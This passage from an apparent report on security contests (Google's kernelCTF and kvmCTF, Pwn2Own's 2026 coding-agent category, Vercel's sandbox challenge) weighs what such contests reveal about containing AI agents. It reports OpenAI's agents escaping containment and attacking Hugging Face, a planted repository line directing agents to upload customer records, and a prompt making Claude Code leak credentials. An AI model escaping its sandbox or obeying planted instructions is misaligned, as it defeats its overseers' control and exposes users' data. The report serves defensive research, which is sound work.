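Unlike Pwn2Own, kCTF also paid for exploits of flaws that others had found and that already had a fix. According to Google's *Expanding our exploit reward program to Chrome and Cloud* (2023), this was the first time researchers could earn bounties for such exploits, and it helped Google understand which parts of the kernel people exploit most. Paying for these exploits looks sensible after the container breakout at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, which relied on a flaw of this kind.

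Google had to raise its maximum reward from $50,000 in 2021 to about $91,000 in February 2022 and $133,000 that August. Koczka (2023) told a security mailing list in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* that the programme had received 42 exploits by June 2023. Google had paid $1.8 million for them, or about $43,000 each.

Google (2023) reported that 60 percent of submissions over the previous year had exploited a single component, io_uring. This fairly new part of the kernel makes programs faster by letting them hand over many read and write requests at once. Google had paid around $1 million for io_uring exploits alone. It had also built experimental defences against common attack methods, and every submission that got past these defences had used io_uring.

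Google concluded that only trusted components should use io_uring for the time being. Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due To Security Vulnerabilities* reports that Google disabled io_uring in Chrome OS, blocked Android apps from using it and began work on switching it off by default in GKE Autopilot, a cloud service that runs customers' containers. Unlike fixes for individual flaws, these restrictions protected users from io_uring flaws that nobody had found yet.

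The 60 percent figure probably overstates how much of the kernel's weakness lay in io_uring. Entrants look where others have already won, and Google lists the flaws behind successful entries on a public spreadsheet, so some may have chosen io_uring because earlier entrants had won with it. Any overstatement matters less than it might seem, because people kept finding serious flaws in io_uring and Google could restrict it in several products without breaking them.

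### kernelCTF and kvmCTF

In June 2023 Google moved its kernel bounty to a new programme, kernelCTF, with the same maximum reward of $133,337. Entrants could attack a recent long-term version of Linux, the kernels in Google's own container system, or a kernel with Google's experimental defences. Google rarely updates the last of these, leaving known flaws open so that entrants can concentrate on beating the defences.

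Google's rules from around the start of 2024 set a base reward of $21,337 for the long-term version. An exploit that worked in at least 90 percent of runs earned another $10,000. A zero-day earned another $20,000, as did an exploit that worked without unprivileged user namespaces, a feature that gives ordinary programs access to more of the kernel. In response to the io_uring finding, Google also switched io_uring off in the long-term version and paid half as much for exploits that used it on the container kernels.

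Google's publication policy is nearly the opposite of Pwn2Own's, under which the exploit becomes ZDI's property. An entrant with a zero-day first sends Google the flag and a digital fingerprint of the exploit, to prove the exploit exists without revealing how it works. The entrant reports the flaw to the Linux kernel's security team within seven days, and Google sees the details only after there is a fix. Google recommends that entrants publish the exploit 30 days after the flaw becomes public. It pays only once the exploit is published and the 30 days have passed.

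*ExploitGym* (2026), the benchmark that OpenAI was running when its agents escaped, includes tasks built from published kernelCTF entries. Google presumably did not foresee this use when it asked people to document their exploits carefully.

A related programme, kvmCTF, covers KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Google Cloud, Android and Firecracker all use it. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) explains that entrants book time on a guest virtual machine that has a physical machine to itself, and try to attack the host through a zero-day in KVM. A full escape pays $250,000. Lesser results pay from $10,000, for a limited ability to read the host's memory, to $100,000, for the ability to write anywhere in it. As with kernelCTF, Google receives the details only once a fix is public, at the same time as everyone else.

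The price is a benchmark for anyone else who wants to buy an escape. An entrant who could escape Firecracker through a flaw in KVM would probably have earned more by adapting the exploit for Google's programme than by taking it to Berlin for $70,000.

Recent results from these two programmes are harder to find. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid a record of more than $17 million in bounties to over 700 researchers. It gives no separate figures for kernelCTF or kvmCTF, so it does not show whether anyone has collected the $250,000. In 2026, as AI tools produced a surge of vulnerability reports, Google changed its bounties in ways that may lower the payment for a single bug. A full chain against Chrome was still worth up to $250,000, according to SecurityWeek. Google apparently expects single flaws to become easy to find with AI sooner than complete escapes do.

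### What the prizes bought

These records don't support treating a prize as the market price of an escape. In 2011 Google offered $20,000 for breaking Chrome and nobody claimed it. When the top prizes rose to $60,000 the next year, three entrants broke Chrome in one week, though it had not become three times weaker. One of the three, VUPEN, also had a motive other than money. Bekrar told ZDNet, in an interview summarised by Datamation, that VUPEN wanted Chrome to fall first because of the previous year's headlines that no one could hack it.

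Prize amounts also don't track difficulty very well over time. MWR Labs won $100,000 in 2013 by combining a Chrome flaw with a Windows kernel flaw. In Berlin in 2025 the same combination still paid $100,000, over a quarter less after inflation, even though Google had spent twelve more years hardening Chrome. An unclaimed prize shows that nobody who had an escape wanted to sell it on those terms by that date. When someone does claim a prize, they have chosen which flaw to sell, as VUPEN did with its Flash flaw.

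The flaws themselves are a more solid benefit. Pwn2Own gives makers a few, each with a working exploit. Because a win normally closes the target, the maker learns one way through the barrier but not much about how many others there are. The kernel programmes provided more evidence of that because they took entries for years against much the same target and paid for known flaws as well as new ones. A developer deciding which part of its agent sandbox to remove or rebuild would learn more from forty entries over three years than from two in an afternoon.

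Whether these contests made their targets safer is disputed, and the people most confident that they did work for the organisers. Childs credits Pwn2Own with drawing researchers' attention to a class of memory error called use-after-free. Many reports of such errors followed, and Microsoft responded by building general protections against them into Internet Explorer. Gorenc points to 2017, when VMware released two patches in the week before the contest after several months without any. He also thinks the contest encouraged Microsoft to patch Hyper-V, although no contestant tried to attack it that year.

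The Microsoft example is weaker than it looks. Microsoft normally releases security updates on the second Tuesday of the month, which in March 2017 was the day before the contest opened. It had also skipped its February release, so it would have had a large batch of patches that day with or without Pwn2Own. VMware's timing more strongly suggests that the contest influenced its patching.

There is also good evidence for the rival explanation, that security improved mainly because of the makers' own engineering. Every browser at Pwn2Own faced the same contest, so the contest can't explain why Safari and Internet Explorer were hacked in 2010 and 2011 while Chrome survived. Google had shipped Chrome with a sandbox in 2008, before anyone had hacked it at the contest. When VUPEN used a Flash flaw against Chrome in 2012, Google and Adobe were already working on a version of Flash that would run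 inside Chrome's main sandbox, and Chrome OS devices already had it. Gorenc concedes that Pwn2Own "didn't force all of these improved security features," and says only that software might "possibly" have become more secure without it.

No browser from the same years developed without contests, so nobody can measure how much of the improvement came from them. Most plausibly, engineering produced the hardening and contests sometimes changed what the engineers worked on. The restriction of io_uring is the clearest example, because Google announced the decision together with the contest entries. Google also gave reasons that didn't depend on the contest, such as how new the component was, and might eventually have restricted it anyway, but it kept the component in its products until the entries had accumulated.

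In each of the better examples, the software's maker had staff ready to act on submissions. Google had engineers who could study a full exploit and add defences within weeks, and the authority to disable a kernel feature across its products. An AI developer without that capacity could run the same contest and fix only a few flaws, leaving its sandbox otherwise no stronger.

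## Coding agents as targets at Pwn2Own in 2026

Pwn2Own first included coding agents as targets in May 2026, two months before the summer's containment failures became public, so the new category wasn't a response to them. It was probably the closest any public contest had come to testing the boundaries around OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents. ZDI, which organises Pwn2Own, ran the category in Berlin in May and again in Cork, Ireland, in October.

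### Ten working exploits in Berlin

The Berlin contest ran from 14 to 16 May at OffensiveCon, a security conference. ZDI paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, in products from Microsoft Exchange to NVIDIA's software for running AI models. In the coding agent category, entrants attacked OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Desktop, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The results that Childs posted for ZDI on each of the three days add up as follows:

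| Target | Attempts | Successes | Collisions | Failures | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $10,000 |
| All coding agents | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | $205,000 |

In a collision, the exploit works on stage but relies on a flaw that someone else has already found or reported, so it usually earns less. Counting collisions, ten of the eleven exploits worked, and the other, against Codex, didn't work within the time limit. This success rate doesn't measure the odds of breaking a coding agent, because people register only when they have an exploit they expect to work. But each of the four products had at least one flaw that an outsider could exploit in the version ZDI had installed.

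Coding agents were the targets of a quarter of the 44 attempts in Berlin, and those attempts won 16 percent of the prize money. The highest prize in the category, $40,000, went to a team from Compass Security that exploited a single flaw in Codex. On the same day, Orange Tsai of the DEVCORE team won $175,000 for escaping the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser, which took four flaws. By the number of flaws needed, Codex was closer to the laptops of the first Pwn2Own, which were also broken with one flaw, than to a modern browser. That number is a crude measure of security, since one memory error was enough later in the week to break VMware ESXi, which companies use to run virtual machines and which contestants have attacked before.

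ZDI also let people keep attacking a target after the first win, for half the prize money or less. In the older format a win usually closed the target, so the maker learned of one way in, but this time OpenAI learned of three. Childs lists a second success against Codex the next day, by Sina Kheirkhah of Summoning Team, and Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs added a third on the last day. Each earned $20,000.

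How OpenAI should respond to these three flaws depends on how much they had in common. In *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Three* (2026), Security Affairs describes three different techniques and infers that the weakness is broader than one narrow flaw. But in TrendAI's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), a researcher who took part in some of the disclosures for the organiser says that the Codex flaws were similar and that the general idea behind them was already known, though most still counted as separate. (ZDI now carries Trend Micro's TrendAI brand.) The researcher saw more of the evidence. If the flaws are variations on one idea, fixing them individually will leave others, and OpenAI would do better to look for a change that removes the whole group, as Google did when it restricted io_uring.

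Claude Code's results are harder to interpret because all three exploits worked but none was new. Anthropic already knew about the flaw that a Viettel Cyber Security researcher used on the first day. Childs reports that on the last day, Compass Security's entry used the same flaw as an earlier attempt, and the Out Of Bounds team's entry used one that someone had already disclosed. A charitable interpretation is that few easy flaws were left, since separate teams kept finding the same ones. But three attempts are limited evidence, and teams that search with similar AI tools may look in the same places. Known flaws can also still put users at risk, since the first-day exploit worked on the installed version even though Anthropic knew about the flaw.

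TrendAI's account differs slightly from the daily results. It counts four teams against Claude Code, apparently including the one that attacked Claude Desktop, and only two collisions. It also names STAR Labs instead of Compass Security as the second team to break Cursor. The daily posts are the better source because they record each attempt and its prize. TrendAI blames the flaws in all three companies' products on the same two causes: older developer tools with more power than an agent needs, and misplaced trust between agents and their users.

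### What happened when the contest filled up

The attackers also used AI. All the contestants the TrendAI researcher asked during the disclosures had used a language model at some stage, nearly all of them for the explanatory paper that each winner must submit. Many had used a coding agent to look for flaws, and everyone reported a high rate of false alarms at that stage. According to a longer TrendAI report on the contest, a small number of teams worked entirely without AI. The two accounts probably differ because the researcher attended only some of the disclosures for AI products. Nobody there reported using Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that wasn't yet public, so the Berlin results mostly show what skilled people could do with the ordinary tools of spring 2026.

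In 2026, Pwn2Own reached capacity for the first time in its 19 years, and ZDI stopped taking entries before the planned deadline. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) gives the date as 7 May, a week before the contest. Places are limited because ZDI's staff have to check the research behind each entry, set up the exact hardware and watch the attempt live. One researcher, Ryotkak, spent three weeks trying to register before learning that the contest was full.

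Some of the people who missed out went public. Hackread writes of "dozens" but names only a few. A researcher called ggwhyp demonstrated an attack on Firefox. FuzzingLabs had an attack on an Oracle database and now planned to share it outside the contest. A group called xchglabs reportedly had the most vulnerabilities ready, 86, in systems such as NVIDIA's software, Docker, the PyTorch machine-learning library and Linux's KVM.

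That is nearly twice as many as the 47 ZDI bought during the whole contest, but the two numbers aren't comparable. ZDI's 47 had passed a live demonstration and a check for duplicates, while Hackread doesn't mention anyone outside the group checking the 86. Hackread reports that xchglabs was sending its findings to the companies while posting details online, but doesn't report how many companies the group had contacted or how long they had to respond before the details appeared.

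These disclosures could also hurt the people who got a place. If a rejected entrant reports a flaw and the maker fixes it before the contest, an admitted entrant who planned to use the same flaw loses months of work. Every coding agent collision in Berlin paid $10,000 or $20,000, so Hackread's warning that such contestants would get nothing was too pessimistic for those whose exploits still worked on stage. An entrant whose exploit no longer works has little choice but to withdraw. Two people withdrew Firefox entries on the first day, which fits Hackread's worry, but entrants withdraw for many reasons, and TrendAI declined to speculate about them.

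The daily results list five withdrawals in total, so at least five places went unused after ZDI had turned people away. A waiting list might have filled some of them. More importantly for a developer considering a contest, announcing a large prize gets people to build exploits, and those exploits still exist if the organiser has no room for them. ZDI could at least point rejected entrants to its year-round purchasing programme, and Google had kvmCTF for escapes through KVM. A developer running a one-off contest would need a similar way to take reports from people who don't get a place, or some of those reports will end up on the internet.

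### The rules for Cork

ZDI announced its next contest on 21 July, the day OpenAI first disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Childs (2026) wrote in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* that there were new limits on who could take part because of the "overwhelming" number of registrations and last-minute entries in Berlin.

Entrants now needed lifetime earnings of at least $15,000 from ZDI, through earlier contests or its regular bounty programme. ZDI could make up to ten exceptions for newcomers, and it would close registration once it had 80 complete entries. The earnings threshold selects for people whose work ZDI has already checked, which should cut the time it spends on entries that don't work. The threshold is also fairly high. The Doyensec researcher who broke into Codex in Berlin with an already known flaw earned $10,000, and with no other earnings from ZDI would have needed one of the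 ten exceptions to enter again in Cork.

Trend Micro's rules also limited each entrant to five entries and one attack per target, and required entrants to demonstrate their exploits in person. Even if ZDI had admitted xchglabs, the group could have shown only a fraction of its list under these rules.

In the coding agent category, an attack must start from something the entrant controls and an agent might handle in ordinary use, such as a web page, a repository or a media file. It must run the entrant's code on the machine and then do something outside the agent's intended sandbox and permissions. ZDI installs the agent on Windows 11 in its default configuration, with its sandbox and isolation features as shipped, and doesn't use any mode that skips permission prompts.

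The rules describe several situations in which this can happen. In one, the user already trusts the agent's working folder and gives only common, harmless instructions during a single session. In another, the user has just opened an unfamiliar repository, and the exploit has to succeed before the user agrees to trust that repository. Outsiders had found flaws of the second type in Claude Code in 2025.

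Suppose an online shop's repository contains a planted line telling agents to upload customer records. An entry that only persuades the model to send the records wins no prize, because the rules exclude coercive prompts and jailbreaks. But the entry qualifies if a file in the repository triggers a flaw in the agent's software that makes code run outside the sandbox.

Trend Micro doesn't give its reasons for these exclusions, but its request that prompts be "model-agnostic" suggests one. An exploit that works whichever model is behind the agent must depend on a flaw in the surrounding software, which the maker can fix with an update. Persuasion depends on the particular model and may work in one run but fail in the next, so a contest that allows three ten-minute attempts would partly reward luck. ZDI would also struggle to decide whether two persuasive prompts were the same vulnerability,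 which it must do before it can call an entry a collision.

Drawing the line there excludes attacks that can do just as much damage. The malicious prompt that got Claude Code to leak credentials in Anthropic's internal exercise would have earned nothing in Cork. The discovery that files could leave Claude Cowork would probably have earned nothing either, because no code had to run outside the sandbox.

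Claude Code and Codex were the only targets in the category, with a prize of $40,000 each. ZDI offered the same amount for taking over a Philips hub that controls smart lights, and $50,000 for a Sonos speaker. A remote attack on a Google Pixel 10 or an iPhone 17 was worth $300,000. These amounts suggest that ZDI expected to get coding agent exploits fairly cheaply, which was reasonable because it had bought several in Berlin for $40,000 or less each.

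### Codex falls again

The Cork contest opened on 6 October. The schedule in Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) mentions more than 60 entries, so the cap of 80 apparently didn't keep anyone out, although the earnings threshold may have. The rules allowed four days, but Zero Day Initiative (2026) posted the final results on the third day. Gibson's *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (2026) reports 98 zero-days and $1,262,000 in awards. That was 25 more zero-days than at the previous year's contest in Ireland.

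Ikotas Labs successfully attacked Codex on the first evening. Antipov (2026) writes in *Pwn2Own за один день взломал Galaxy S26, Codex, Oracle AI Database*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, that the team needed only one flaw and received the full $40,000. ZDI usually pays less for a flaw that was already known, so it presumably accepted this one as new. Antipov (2026) writes in *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн* that Ikotas won the whole contest with $361,000, most of it for a Pixel 10 exploit. Neither report mentions an attempt on Claude Code.

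The same company had therefore broken Codex twice in five months. The second exploit had to be new, because the rules in Cork required a previously unknown flaw. The 90 days that makers get to fix flaws from Berlin had run out in mid-August, and OpenAI may well have fixed everything it learned about in May. A second success can't show whether Codex had become harder to break, but it does show that fixing the flaws from one contest hadn't made it safe from the next. This is quite a good argument for holding contests regularly instead of expecting a single one to settle whether an agent's sandbox is secure.

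### A planted file and an agent that wants out

Both contests tested whether a product's default boundary holds up against malicious content. This risk affects many people, because programmers open repositories written by strangers every day and most probably keep the default settings. A developer can learn directly from ten working exploits how well it protects those customers, and its engineers can see where to start.

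At Pwn2Own, a person on the outside tries to break in through the agent, so the contests didn't test whether a laboratory could contain a model that was trying to leave. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the agents themselves were the attackers. They were already running code inside the environment, and there were more than a thousand of them on the message board alone. They also had weeks, compared with half an hour at Pwn2Own.

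The rules would also have excluded the routes that those agents took. An entry has to begin with a vulnerability in the registered product, not in a package server beside it. Third-party add-ons don't count unless they come with the agent. Flaws that are already public earn a reduced prize at best, and the container breakout at OpenAI on 19 July depended on one. These rules are sensible for a contest about products, but they mean that Anthropic and OpenAI can't cite a good result at Pwn2Own as evidence about their research environments.

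A flaw that lets an attacker's planted file run code outside the sandbox might also let a model escape, since an agent can write files too. Fixing the flaw blocks both. How much this helps a laboratory depends on whether it runs the same software internally. Codex on a Windows laptop has little in common with a research cluster where every workload runs in a microVM.

Other results from Berlin are probably more informative about that kind of environment. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit lets programs inside a container use the company's graphics chips, for instance to run a language model. Two of the three attempts on it succeeded, earning $50,000 and $25,000. Nguyen Hoang Thach of STAR Labs earned $200,000 for getting out of a virtual machine on VMware ESXi, taking over the host and altering another guest on the same machine. A company that rents sandboxes to competing customers has to prevent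 this kind of attack. Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose engineers created Firecracker, co-sponsored the contest so that ZDI could raise the rewards for breaking Firecracker, but the daily results list no attempts on it.

### The part the AI developers played

OpenAI and Anthropic played little part in these contests. The rules for Cork name Trend Micro as the sponsor, and TrendAI's report on Berlin names AWS as co-sponsor without mentioning either AI company in that role. Makers learn the target categories in advance, but not which flaws contestants will use. After a successful attack, their role is to say whether they already knew about the flaw and then fix it. In Berlin, the organiser and its co-sponsor paid for five successful attacks on Codex and Cursor.

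This arrangement serves the developers well, but leaving the contest to a third party has drawbacks. Trend Micro sells security products and uses what it learns from the contest to protect its own customers before the makers' fixes are ready. By 19 May, three days after the Berlin contest, TrendAI had shipped nine network filters against flaws shown there, none of which covered a coding agent. TrendAI considers monitoring on the user's own machine better protection for AI products, and it also sells software for that. This commercial interest may bias its warnings about how exposed coding agents are, although the successful attacks on stage don't depend on its opinion.

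A developer that leaves everything to ZDI also has no say over which parts of its system people attack, but sponsorship would give it some. AWS used its money to draw attention to Firecracker. In *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*, Childs (2025) thanks Meta as a partner and the storage makers Synology and QNAP as co-sponsors, and Meta's WhatsApp was one of that year's targets. Companies have thus already helped fund contests that target their own products, without having to organise the event or judge the entries.

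OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same for its coding agent immediately, since anyone can install the product and study it. Paying for attacks on a research environment would take more work. ZDI's staff could run the contest, but entrants would need a copy of the environment to practise on, and only the developer could build one.

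## Vercel's million-dollar sandbox challenge

Nobody at Pwn2Own Berlin tried to break Firecracker, although AWS had put up money to encourage attempts. Three months later Vercel, which runs its customers' agents in Firecracker microVMs, offered up to $1 million to outside researchers who successfully attacked its sandbox service. The challenge ran through HackerOne from 18 August to 1 September 2026.

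Vercel's challenge is the closest precedent for OpenAI or Anthropic inviting the public to escape from an agent's sandbox. Entrants attacked the live service that paying customers were using. They also started with their own code already running inside the sandbox, as an agent trying to escape would.

### What counted as an escape

The rules covered two boundaries. The first, which Vercel calls the compute boundary, separates each microVM from the host and from other customers' sandboxes. An entrant could win by reaching the host, by reading, changing or running anything in someone else's sandbox, or by crashing it.

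The other was the network boundary, meaning the firewall on the host. Here an entrant could win without leaving the microVM, by contacting a destination that the customer hadn't permitted, getting data out, or obtaining the passwords and keys that the firewall adds to outgoing requests. Pwn2Own's rules for coding agents were narrower, since an entry in Cork had to make code run outside the agent's sandbox. If a program in the online shop's sandbox had sent customer records past the firewall to a forbidden address, the entrant would have had a case for a prize from Vercel but not from Pwn2Own.

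Vercel excluded escapes that went no further than the guest. It runs each customer's code in a container inside the microVM, but treats the container as a convenience for programmers, not a barrier. It also listed kinds of flaw it already knew about and would count as duplicates. Entrants who found a weakness only by analysing code, without breaking anything, got no money.

The rewards depended on severity:

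| Severity | Reward per report |
|---|---|
| Critical | $25,000 to $50,000 |
| High | $10,000 to $25,000 |
| Medium | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Low | $1,000 to $5,000 |

Vercel offered the full $50,000 for a flaw that let an attacker read or modify another customer's data. Vercel itself decided how severe each flaw was, based on the greatest impact the entrant could demonstrate, and paid once per underlying flaw, even if it allowed several kinds of damage.

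Vercel was therefore unlikely to pay out the full $1 million. It would have had to pay the maximum award twenty times to spend the whole pool, and it reserved the right to close the contest early if the money ran out.

Vercel's rules defined a win by what the attacker achieved, regardless of which software was at fault. This mattered a lot because the flaw that beat the sandbox was in neither KVM nor Firecracker. Google's kvmCTF pays five times as much for a full escape but requires a flaw in KVM, so it might not have paid for this one.

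### What PwnEscape did, and where

Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found the flaw, now known as PwnEscape, during the contest and reported it privately. The flaw was in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), code inside a virtual machine could use the flaw to read the host's memory, crash the host or take control of it.

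Yibelo demonstrated only the first of these on Vercel's service. Vercel confirmed that he had read memory from its production hosts, about 32 bytes at a time, and that an attacker could keep repeating the read. A host's memory may contain fragments of whatever the machine is working on, so a patient attacker might have collected something valuable. But Vercel said no report in the contest showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data.

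The crash and the takeover happened on Yibelo's own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. He was clear about this, calling the takeover "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment." (Root is the administrator account on a Linux machine.)

Early news reports blurred the distinction. On 3 October, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wrote on X that the company had confirmed a "KVM 0day", and Yibelo said he had a "full VM escape". Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) separated Yibelo's claims from what Rauch had confirmed. But Antipov's *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (2026) said in its Russian headline that Vercel had confirmed a complete escape from the virtual machine, when Vercel confirmed only the memory leak on its own service.

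Rauch's post also started a second mistake by placing the flaw in KVM. Almost three weeks later, Blanco (2026), in *PwnEscape*, still called it a KVM flaw in the headline, despite explaining in the article that it isn't one. This matters because a company that checked only its virtual machine software for the flaw would have been looking in the wrong place.

Yibelo had good reason to keep the worst results in his laboratory, because crashing one of Vercel's hosts would have taken down every sandbox on it, including those of uninvolved customers. When a contest requires live proof on a shared service, entrants can responsibly show less of a flaw the more destructive it is. Google's kvmCTF avoids this problem by reserving a physical machine for each entrant. An AI developer could likewise set aside a few machines to learn whether an attack that works in a researcher's laboratory also works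 on its own configuration. Vercel's contest did not establish this for the takeover.

Firerun cites a Cybersecurity News report that Yibelo received $50,000. If so, Vercel applied its rules generously, because the top rate was for access to another customer's data, which nobody had demonstrated. The payment is still only a twentieth of the pool. The press focused on PwnEscape and wrote little about the other entries, so this one payment is weak evidence of what the contest cost overall or how many smaller holes people found.

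Yibelo's reward was also modest compared with those in earlier contests. In 2025, Pwn2Own offered $70,000 for an escape from Firecracker. Vercel paid little for a serious flaw, perhaps because its contest was open when pwn.ai was ready to look.

### From private report to public fix

A permanent fix had to come from the people who maintain Linux. Michael S. Tsirkin of Red Hat, a company that sells a version of Linux to businesses, wrote the change. The main events ran as follows:

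| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 August to 1 September | Vercel's contest |
| 3 October | Rauch publicly confirms a zero-day |
| 14 October | Linux's maintainers merge the fix into the main version of the kernel |
| 15 October | pwn.ai publishes the technical details |
| 16 October | AlmaLinux, a free version of Linux, offers patched kernels for testing |

Vercel and the kernel's maintainers thus knew about the flaw before the public could read how it worked, as is usual in coordinated disclosure. But unless someone had warned them privately, other cloud providers had only one day between the fix and the technical write-up. Most companies don't install the main version of the kernel directly. They wait for a supplier such as Red Hat to package and test it, and Blanco notes that AlmaLinux's test kernels appeared before Red Hat had issued a formal advisory for its own business version.

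Vercel pointed out that almost every large cloud uses the same layer of the Linux kernel to keep its customers apart, so the flaw put all of them at risk, not just Vercel's product. Companies that had never heard of the contest had to update their machines because of it. They would have been exposed to the flaw anyway, but they didn't choose when it became public.

They also got conflicting advice on how urgent it was. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. Red Hat gave it 8.8, and Ubuntu, another widely used version of Linux, listed it as medium. A company that rushes only critical updates could have rushed this one or waited, depending on whose rating it followed.

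Part of the difficulty may be that PwnEscape is dangerous only in some settings. To use it, an attacker must already be running code inside a guest virtual machine. That limits the risk for a business whose virtual machines run only its own software, but not for a company that runs AI agents, because the agents already run code inside a guest. If the hosts under OpenAI's new research microVMs run Linux with the same networking code, PwnEscape may have threatened OpenAI as much as Vercel.

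The Hacker News explains that the repair was also deliberately incomplete. It added a check in five places, and Tsirkin called it "a defence in depth measure". In October pwn.ai withheld the full series of steps from leaking memory to controlling a host. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that researchers have used the flaw to break out of Firecracker. As of mid-October, no one had reported criminals or spies using it.

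### The AI model in the search

Yibelo's firm used AI to help find PwnEscape. He told The Hacker News that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was "the primary reasoning engine" in the firm's research system, Omega-Pwn. The system keeps track of hypotheses, failed attempts and experimental results so that an investigation can continue over many long sessions. People directed the work, challenged the model's findings and tested the interesting ones on real machines.

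GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack on Hugging Face, which makes this result more worrying for containment than an ordinary contest win. A developer that puts a model this strong in a microVM is relying on a barrier that GPT-5.6 Sol has found a way to defeat with expert help. An agent alone would lack pwn.ai's guidance and test machines, and that could make a large difference.

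Rauch had hoped that the contest would clarify this sort of question. In The Stack's *Vercel puts 1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox*, he said he looked forward to "bringing transparency to what frontier models can and cannot do" against real safeguards. Shortly before the contest, Vercel's chief technology officer had directed an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at the sandbox, with no safeguards on what the model would attempt. The model failed to escape, although it mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas, and wrote a tool for feeding malformed input to software.

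These two attempts used different models and tools, and probably very different amounts of time, so they don't establish that human experts made the difference. To learn what models can do, an organiser would have to ask each entrant which model they used, how long it ran and what people contributed, and ideally invite some entries in which the model worked alone. This would be easy to add to the rules. Entrants might exaggerate or conceal the model's role, so the organiser would also need to see at least some of the records.

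### The leak that AIR found

On 12 October, six weeks after the contest closed, the security startup AIR announced a weakness in Vercel's other boundary. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that an agent could get data to an attacker's server even though the sandbox itself communicated only with approved servers, so the sandbox's own traffic would have looked normal.

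AIR's chief technology officer, Niv Hoffman, called it "a very hard leak to patch". He said his team had contacted Vercel, which replied that it needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the problem. He also said AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the leak but could not rule it out. This is only AIR's account, and AIR sells security for AI. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment.

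Vercel's contest had offered money for getting data past the firewall. Smalley doesn't say when AIR contacted Vercel, or whether AIR or anyone else reported the weakness during the contest. AIR thought the weakness had existed for a long time, so it was probably there for entrants to find in August. If they missed it, two weeks of public attack failed to uncover a significant weakness in one of the two barriers being tested. If someone did report it, the search worked well enough but the repair was slow.

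Vercel's prize structure may help explain why the challenge missed a firewall leak. The top prize was for reaching another tenant's data, which, as IT Brief New Zealand observed at the launch, put the emphasis on keeping customers apart. A firewall leak mainly exposes the data of the customer whose agent is misbehaving, so entrants could reasonably expect a smaller prize for finding one. With only two weeks, they had good reason to focus on the microVM instead.

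This emphasis suits a company that rents space to competing customers better than it suits an AI developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got online through a package server, without needing to reach a host or a neighbour's sandbox. Vercel made much the same point in its own announcement, that an agent needs only one network path the designers overlooked. A developer that copied Vercel's contest would be wise to offer as much for a route past the network controls as for an escape from the virtual machine.

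### The contest after React2Shell

Vercel had already run a million-dollar challenge in December 2025, under greater pressure from attacks using React2Shell, a flaw that let attackers run code on websites built with vulnerable versions of Next.js, Vercel's web framework. While website owners updated their software, Vercel relied on a firewall to recognise and block the attacks. The firewall blocked more than 6 million attempts in the weeks after the flaw became public, including 2.3 million in one 24-hour period.

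Vercel paid outsiders to find ways past this firewall. *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports that the company worked with 116 researchers, paid out over $1 million and shipped 20 updates to the firewall in 48 hours. Ubl, who wrote the post, says Vercel paid $50,000 for each of 20 unique techniques.

In the firewall contest, Vercel spent roughly the million dollars it had advertised. Finding a new way to disguise a known attack is generally easier than finding an unknown hole in a virtual machine's isolation, and every success earned the same high payout. It also helped that Vercel owned the faulty component, the firewall, so its engineers could change it and protect every website on the platform within hours. By contrast, the main version of Linux had no fix for PwnEscape until six weeks after the sandbox contest ended.

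An AI developer has a reason to begin with the parts it built itself, because it can fix those faster. Entrants who attacked a network proxy like the one that failed at Anthropic would probably find flaws that Anthropic could fix in days. Attacks on the underlying kernel may uncover more serious flaws, but the developer would have to wait for others to fix them and consider everyone else exposed in the meantime.

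That one contest produced twenty techniques also suggests that nobody should rely on this kind of filter for long. Vercel described its firewall rules as only the first line of defence and added a separate protection on the servers to stop React2Shell attacks from running code. Like Google when it restricted io_uring, Vercel went beyond patching individual entries and limited what a successful attacker could do.

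### How much of it was advertising

Vercel sells sandboxes, and the contest was clearly meant to help sell them. It opened while the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were fresh in customers' minds. ITPro reported in its headline that there was "$1 million up for grabs", although a single finding could earn at most $50,000. Vercel announced, before anyone had submitted a report, that it was working "with the best researchers in the world".

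Even the successful attack was good for Vercel's business in some ways. According to The Hacker News, pwn.ai said that Vercel had hardened its sandbox beyond the industry's usual standards and that it could find no misconfiguration. Pwn.ai has an interest in saying so, because a stronger target makes its own success more impressive. But Yibelo found the flaw in code that Vercel hadn't written, which supports the praise.

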